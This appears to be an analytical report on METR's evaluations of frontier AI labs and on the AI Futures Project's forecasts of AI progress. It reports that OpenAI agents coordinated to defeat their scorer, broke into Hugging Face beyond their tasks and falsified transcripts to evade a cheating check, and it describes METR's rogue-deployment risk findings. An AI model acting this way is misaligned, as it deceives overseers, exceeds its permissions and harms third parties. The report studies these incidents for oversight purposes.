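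METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives both levels for each model. A model with a 4-hour horizon may finish in minutes, so the horizon is not the time the model spends working.

The original paper estimated the horizon of the best models at about 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that were hard enough. Only 14 of the first 170 tasks took a person eight hours or more, so a few successes or failures could change the result a lot. In January, METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks, including 31 that take at least eight hours, which narrowed the margins of error for the newest models.

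*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November the horizon's doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate of doubling every seven months. The best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours, more than three working days for a person, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

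Whether answers can be checked matters a great deal because developers train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which is easiest when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. METR therefore also tried tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In another, models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the results. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score work too, so the gap may be temporary.

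It is also expensive to time several experts on a task that takes each of them a week. METR therefore has to estimate how long a person would need for some of the new tasks, and any error in those estimates directly affects the horizon.

The time horizon can't easily score above the lowest grade of uptake, because it includes no recommendation for a company to follow. Outside the labs, people have mainly used it in forecasts.

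### The Frontier Risk Report

A time horizon describes what a model can do when asked, whereas METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined whether the agents that labs use for their own work might act without being asked. METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It was concerned about a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge.

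METR gathered evidence on what the agents could do, whether they pursued aims their developers had not given them, and whether the companies' monitoring would catch them. It concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR collected dozens of incidents across the industry in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions. Even an agent that is only trying to pass a test may have a reason to hide what it is doing.

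"Minimal" and "plausibly" both limit the claim. A small group of agents running unnoticed would meet the definition even if staff could shut them down as soon as they noticed them. METR also called the exercise a pilot, and by the time it published, the companies had had two months to build newer models and change their monitoring. One advantage of this evidence over some of METR's later work is that METR reported that, apart from cases noted in the text, the four companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

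All four companies must have read the findings, because each received a private report and approved what METR could disclose. No public record links a particular change at a lab to the report. Two months after it appeared, agents at OpenAI did much of what METR had warned about.

### The attack on Hugging Face

When OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, The Decoder reported. METR published its proposal on 28 July, and its staff arrived at OpenAI the following evening. The timing suggests that the two sides had already been talking, so the proposal probably didn't prompt the visit.

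Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on the case with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, but it invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an analysis of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

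OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, and some of the tasks were impossible by accident. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many of those with impossible tasks looked for a general method of fooling the automated scorer. They divided up the work, and some risked their own results by running experiments to inform the others. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although their reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

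OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. If so, hundreds of agents were trying to defeat the system people use to check them, which goes further than stealing an answer once. The agents also expected the scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, and some learned to falsify parts of them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to evade.

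The investigators had far more material than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty of the more than one hundred extracts of raw reasoning in their private report, and they paraphrased others. They did not think the remaining redactions hid anything important to their conclusions.

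The investigators reached no conclusion about how well OpenAI had handled the incident. The agreed scope left out the company's investigation, its planned remedies, earlier incidents during training, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that followed. The investigators praised OpenAI for its openness with them and called the exercise an excellent precedent, but this praise was for giving them access. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. The lack of criticism therefore doesn't show that OpenAI handled the incident well.

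OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August, disclosing that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. OpenAI wrote that the outside investigation had informed its analysis, and that advisers including the security company CrowdStrike had helped it identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. METR had not seen this report in advance and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still had not disclosed some matters.

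OpenAI clearly responded to the findings, and it acted on METR's complaints about missing data within days. It is much harder to say whether METR's work shaped the remedies, since METR did not examine them and CrowdStrike was advising on them. The best evidence of a repair came in October, when METR and Redwood reported weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

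### How Anthropic revised its risk reports

METR's most traceable effect at Anthropic has been on the company's documents. Their work together began with a 2025 pilot, in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared the public draft with the full one and judged the redactions justified on balance.

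Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR reviewed it and received a revised version on 3 March. In its 12 March post, METR (2026) said it expected the public version to change to match the revision, and it published reviews of both versions so that readers could compare them.

A disagreement over another report in the same period was more serious. Anthropic's February risk report argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automated AI research, in which models improve their successors. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic again prepared changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) raised no objection to how the company presented the available evidence, but recommended surveying staff with larger samples and more detailed answers, and reporting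 evidence that would reveal a speed-up earlier.

Anthropic acted on a warning when it rewrote an argument that an outsider had found weak. The revisions changed what it told the public but did not require it to train or release its models differently. They still made the safety report more valuable to the people who rely on it, and Anthropic had nothing to gain commercially from being told that its reasoning fell short.

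### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The argument about automated research led to METR's most ambitious assessment. If AI speeds up AI development, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test it. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve their successors with little human help. Anthropic let METR investigate how far this had gone.

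METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and internal use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

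The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many tests into one score. In simplified terms, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. At that pace, Anthropic's models would gain in one year what had previously taken about two.

METR included models that Anthropic had never released, dating them by when most employees could use them. This closed a serious gap, because an outsider who goes by launch dates misses any unreleased model that is already helping to build the next one.

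Several numbers from the assessment look alike and measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Growth in Anthropic's scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
| 1.5 to 2.8 times | The 95% interval around 1.9, covering only uncertainty in each model's score |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The estimates METR got by analysing the scores in other reasonable ways |
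| 1.4 times | The estimate with models from all developers included |
| About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it could not publish |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of which models to include and is based on a single scale of difficulty. The index has to place tasks on that scale, but there is no natural unit for how much harder one task is than another. If the analyst spaces the hard tasks further apart, recent progress looks faster. Most of the alternatives that METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, whose lower end means hardly any acceleration, is a better summary of the test scores.

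The figure of 1.4 adds to the doubt. METR said the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary recovery look like a surge. But Brinsa notes that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

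The range of 1.3 to 3 is better read as the considered opinion of a group of researchers, not all of whom agreed, than as a confidence interval, which is how Mowshowitz (2026) presented it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Most of the team thought a doubling was likely. They had seen unpublished evidence as well as the scores, and readers can't tell how much it influenced them.

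METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR stressed how uncertain the 80% figure was. It thought other causes had probably mattered a lot in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest of these.

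In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure for their own work, estimating on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a factor of 12 for individuals is compatible with a factor of 2 for the company. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day and a half may still wait a week for the computers to run it, and most experiments fail however quickly someone sets them up. Staff also told METR that they now tried ideas they would once have skipped as too much effort.

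METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described early signs that this might change soon. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

### What a reader can and cannot check

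Readers can follow METR's treatment of the test scores fairly well, because METR published its alternative estimates along with the one it preferred. A sceptic can use them to argue for 1.4 or 1.1. Anyone can also collect the public scores of released models from several companies and look for the same change of pace. METR's time horizons are one such comparison, and they have also been lengthening faster. Both measures are limited because they mostly use tasks with clear answers. In METR's tests of judgement, models could not design a single useful evaluation, which is a reason to doubt that all of Anthropic's research has sped up equally.

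Readers can't check the explanation for the acceleration, or what METR expects to follow from it, in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. Bot Mutiny lists the main categories of redacted material as key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The finding that worried people most was that METR saw no bottleneck, but the public version doesn't show where METR looked or what it saw. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure what to make of it, so other experts might have read it differently.

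METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as the work needed to produce the figures, but the split would be good evidence of how the company weighs safety against speed.

For the rest, readers have to decide how much they trust METR. It helped them somewhat by disclosing that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also showed that it wasn't only trying to please its host by openly criticising the redactions, while noting that such criticism could lose it access to companies in future.

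Anthropic has confirmed the main result, but this is weaker support than it seems because the company sold shares to the public at around the time the assessment appeared. A finding that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before is attractive to investors, even though it alarms people worried about control.

### The early-warning threshold

With the assessment, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report that dealt with automated research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before models become dangerous.

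Anthropic and METR disagreed over how to describe the speed-up from AI. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up but put it below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's private central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

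The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so nobody can say with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold, which is a good reason not to tell the public it was below. A threshold also gives a company a motive to come in just under it, and here the company made both the estimate and the rule. Without access to the private report, METR could not have known that Anthropic's doubts were greater than its public wording suggested, and this is perhaps the clearest benefit of employee-like access so far.

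### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

Anthropic formally answered a month later, after Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious, but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White described the loss of outside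 verification as a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

This is a full answer by the standards of the second grade. Anthropic accepted the finding, gave its reason for withholding the evidence and conceded the cost. It is harder to show that the company acted on the finding. White pointed to Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down, but Amodei made it before METR had finished its work, so it can't be a response to that work. White also cited a new essay in which Amodei proposes a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and mentioned voluntary steps Anthropic has begun to take in that direction. METR's findings may have strengthened the case for these steps inside the company, but White did not say the findings had prompted any of them.

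Anthropic may have taken a much larger step. In a written parliamentary exchange titled *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the Conservative MP David Reed asked about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister, Chris Elmore, replied in general terms about cooperation with the United States and did not address the pause. Neither connected the pause with METR.

Unsatisfied with White's letter, Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the evidence but does not prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The argument is strong because Anthropic's stated fear is that rival developers would learn from the material, and sharing it confidentially with a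 parliamentary committee would not give it to them. A leak would still be possible, however, and members of Parliament would need expert help to interpret what they received.

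## The AI Futures Project and the test of its forecasts

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration on 5 November 2026. Five days later the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting organisation, moved its forecast dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Few readers can judge that claim from the evidence, since Anthropic redacted much of it. But readers can check how the Project's earlier forecasts turned out, because it dates its forecasts, publishes most of the numbers behind them and grades the results.

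### Scenarios and models

To write a scenario, the Project describes the most likely next few months, treats them as having happened, and asks what would most likely follow. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027*, which is about 50 pages long, was the team's best guess at each step. The team also ran war games and collected comments from experts.

Writing at this level of detail exposes gaps that a general prediction would hide. Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2027 has to say how many chips the leading company owns by then and how China is responding. But a long chain of events is unlikely to happen in full, even when each step is likely. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the full sequence has only an 11% chance. Testing a scenario's direction and speed is therefore fairer than counting the events that failed to happen.

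The dates come from computer models of AI progress, which the authors use to forecast several milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is the equivalent for research. The company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
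- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The authors use this as their definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence.

The April 2025 models relied heavily on the trend in METR's time horizon. They extended it until the horizon seemed long enough for an AI to do a programmer's whole job. A year later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still called this trend the best single piece of evidence on coding automation. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. Given his four-month doubling time, that change alone moved his forecast about six months earlier.

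Nobody knows which of those two figures is right, and no finite horizon may be enough. The authors therefore added two other methods in August, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each author also adjusts the models' dates by judgement. In April 2025, for example, a model gave December 2028 for a milestone slightly beyond the Automated Coder, but Eli Lifland's own forecast was 2030, to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet.

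### How the doubling time moves the date

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so uplift minus 1 measures what AI adds. The uplift method assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists Kokotajlo's estimates as an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder.

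AI's contribution must therefore grow from 1 to 19. Four doublings take it to 16, and it needs about a quarter of another. At five months each, 4.25 doublings take 21 months, which gives May 2028. In general,

T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where T is the waiting time, d is the doubling time, u is today's uplift and U is the uplift needed. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Waiting time | Automated Coder |
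|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 7 months | 20 | 30 months | February 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

Each extra month of doubling time delays the result by more than four months. The uplift needed has much less effect on the date than today's uplift, for which the evidence is poor. One estimate of today's uplift, 4, is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. Another, 1.04, comes from the low end of a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. The two estimates give dates more than two and a half years apart.

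The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The authors suspect that employees overestimate their own speed, but they argue that a constant bias would leave the growth rate unchanged. That is roughly right for the doubling time, but the same bias would still inflate the starting point.

### An objection from a physicist

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the models behind *AI 2027*. It focused on the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking, for example, 10% less time than the last.

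Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes five months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 50 months, so the horizon would become infinite in about four years, whether today's models can manage tasks of an hour or of a minute. titotal objected that the choice of curve determined the date, with little contribution from the data, and that the curve fitted the historical record badly. titotal also found that a graph the forecasters had circulated didn't match their own model.

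The forecasters agreed that the graph was unrepresentative and apologised for it. They withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth, which relied on the gap between labs' public and internal models, and accepted that one of their benchmarks might not belong in the model. They still thought growth would accelerate, because a sufficiently skilled AI, like a skilled person, could keep working on a project of almost any length, and steady exponential growth would never reach that ability.

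Later data support the forecasters on the direction of the trend, since doublings have become shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives the horizon's doubling time as about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These figures can't show whether doublings will keep getting shorter, so titotal's objection to the extrapolation stands. The critique also had some effect, as Lifland moved his median date for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

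### Two scenarios that readers can now check

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In the introduction to *AI 2027*, he recalled that he had meant to continue the story to AGI but had "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The *AI 2027* website says that the earlier essay got many things wrong but anticipated models that reason step by step, the use of more computing power to answer a question, US chip export controls, and $100 million training runs.

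Those predictions were specific and far from obvious in 2021. The essay's clearest miss was its expectation that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would reshape politics. The blog Second Thoughts quotes one of the *AI 2027* authors acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn’t been as effective as feared". Many people also speculated about AI in 2021, and readers went back to Kokotajlo's essay because it had done well. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of skill than the same result from a forecaster chosen in advance.

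*AI 2027* is a better test because it attracted close attention from the day it appeared. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which automates coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues and AI that humans no longer control kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and makes its AI safe, which leaves a small group of executives and officials with enormous power.

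Many of the scenario's earlier predictions have come due:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI got there in October |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |
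| China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | About four months on one index, probably more in practice |
| Leading company secure against major criminal groups and disgruntled staff by mid-2026 | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was, in the authors' view |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) combined the measurable predictions into one figure and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed one year after publication would take about 18 months. They raised the figure to 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. The scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were more accurate. AI agents arrived, impressed people and often failed at ordinary errands, much as the scenario had described.

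Second Thoughts argued that the overall figure of 65% mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. It pointed out that, on the Project's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. That is a serious objection, because the scenario's whole plot depends on faster research. A reply, apparently from one of the scenario's authors, pointed to revenue, which had since overtaken the prediction.

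The graph error that titotal found also complicates the grading. METR's 80% time horizon has grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the faulty graph. The AI Futures Project grades itself against both. A reader who remembers only the published graph would reasonably conclude that the project had expected faster progress.

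Outside comparisons have been fairly favourable to the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting), AI researchers and company leaders, and ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate. Superforecasters had been the most pessimistic. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's revenue figures are an independent check, but he took the figure for the scenario's overall pace from the Project.

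Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that someone can expect high benchmark scores soon but still expect AGI late, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the staff of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI. A correct forecast of benchmark scores can't settle that dispute. Events also haven't yet tested the scenario's most important claim, that automated research would produce superintelligence within about a year.

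### The dates since 2021

The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive, though journalists often treat it as the date they predicted. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were already later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. It suggested reading the story as an unusually fast case, around the 80th percentile for speed.

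The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI at each date. Most come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The two for April 2026 are calculated from the announced shift of about a year and a half.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
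| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all authors | Same range |

In the winter of 2025–26, when the forecast dates moved later, the *Guardian* and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity. Several compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. He had still moved his median by more than two years in nine months.

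### The leap in November 2026

From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. In their August grading, they had still judged the speed-up of research to be well behind schedule. AI did become much more useful in those months, but such a large reversal also suggests that nobody had been measuring the speed-up well.

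The result contradicted the Project's own model. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. The authors said plainly that the result contradicted the model, listed possible explanations and reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

They then extended the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and got dates between July and the end of 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending employees' reports of their own speed gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027, but it moved later when they also required the runs to match the slower pace in May.

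This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because most of the methods rely on evidence from Anthropic, including METR's estimate and employees' reports. In August, Kokotajlo had likewise drawn confidence from three ways of predicting when the Automated Coder would arrive, which gave nearly the same answer. The forecasters acknowledged then that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

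*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the new forecast. Tadepalli, who had earlier written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, argues that METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computers. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computing power would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

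Tadepalli also doubts the employees' reports. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up only 40% of the team's headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. But OpenAI had asked them to compare its latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

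Tadepalli's broadest objection is that METR measured progress at building AI, which is little evidence that the systems produced by automated research will soon match experts in fields where data are scarce and experiments are slow. A reader can therefore accept all of METR's figures and still reject a 2027 date for AGI.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who now works at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published in late November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

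Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and real-world data. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to find more efficient methods fast enough to compensate. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make that the likely outcome, though he doesn't dismiss it. They disagree less about policy than the gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests, since both think that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan. Erdil also made predictions that will soon be testable. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

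Between these positions, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Is repeated revision a fault?

A forecaster who kept the same dates after the events of 2025 and 2026 would be ignoring evidence. Kokotajlo's medians have moved both earlier and later, which also counts in his favour. If his predicted date had slipped by a year every year, readers would have good reason to disregard his forecasts.

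Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. This suggests that each revision was too small, because if forecasters take full account of the evidence each time, nobody should be able to predict which way they will move next. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November, when many people seemed to be catching up with evidence they should have used months before. Forecasters can also overreact, which is harder to rule out when one redacted report changes a whole team's forecasts.

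Revising a forecast is a fault if it lets the forecaster avoid being scored. The Project keeps its old forecasts public, so critics can still grade the 2028 median of April 2025, whatever its forecasters believe now. In August, however, they decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. If companies or governments slow development in 2027, no one will be able to grade the November forecast. The Project's forecasters are among those calling for such a slowdown.

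The spread of the forecast dates is more useful to a minister than any single date. Kokotajlo's median moved by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, which is as long as many laws take to pass and come into force. A policy that makes sense only if AGI arrives in 2027, or only if it doesn't, relies on more precision than the Project has shown.

### What OpenAI added

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with the 2021 essay, which he wrote before joining OpenAI. His median forecast was 2029 when he arrived in 2022 and had fallen to 2027 by that December. It stayed there until after he left, then gradually rose to 2030. He may have seen evidence inside the company that outsiders lacked, or absorbed the expectations of the people around him, and the dates fit both explanations.

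Lifland, who did not come from a frontier lab, has the better-documented record from forecasting competitions. The most important evidence in November 2026 came from METR's current access to Anthropic, and nobody could have supplied it from memories of OpenAI. Lab experience probably helped more with the story than with the dates, for example in describing how a company might use its best model internally long before releasing it.

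Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI helped the work get noticed. Interviewers introduce him as a former OpenAI researcher, and his willingness to give up his equity made him a credible witness to the company's culture. Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, helped write *AI 2027* and brought it many readers. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario had spread far more widely than the team expected.

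### "AI 2040: Plan A" and its readers in government

In July 2026 the Project published a different kind of scenario. *AI 2040: Plan A*, whose lead author is Thomas Larsen, describes what would happen if governments followed the Project's advice. It calls this method "scenario scrutiny", on the view that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody writes out, year by year, what would happen.

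In the story, Congress passes a modest transparency law in 2027, and AI dominates the presidential election of 2028. The candidates debate several options, including Plan D, which is to race ahead, and Plan A, which relies on an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries make their AI research far more transparent to each other, so that neither has to race for fear of what the other is doing. Under the agreement, companies build superintelligence in 2040 instead of about 2030.

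Kokotajlo ranks loss of control over AI first among the dangers that the delay should reduce, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, job loss, and bioterrorism. The plan addresses the first three most directly, since these dangers get worse if one company or country can rush ahead in secret. It also requires two rival governments to trust each other's disclosures for more than a decade, and a single hidden project could end the agreement.

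Within a month of publication, Kokotajlo regretted that almost nothing important happens in the plot before the deal with China. He now thinks serious American regulation should come first, because a country that already restrains its own companies has more to offer in negotiations. On 5 August his colleagues published tentative proposals for such regulation. The scrutiny had exposed a weakness, but only after the team had released the plan. The two labs' endorsement of "Pacing the Frontier" in July had encouraged Kokotajlo.

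Vice President JD Vance is the best-known reader of *AI 2027* in government. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on, which is the obstacle that Plan A later tried to remove. Reading the paper is the lowest grade of uptake, and nothing in the interview suggests that the scenario changed his policy.

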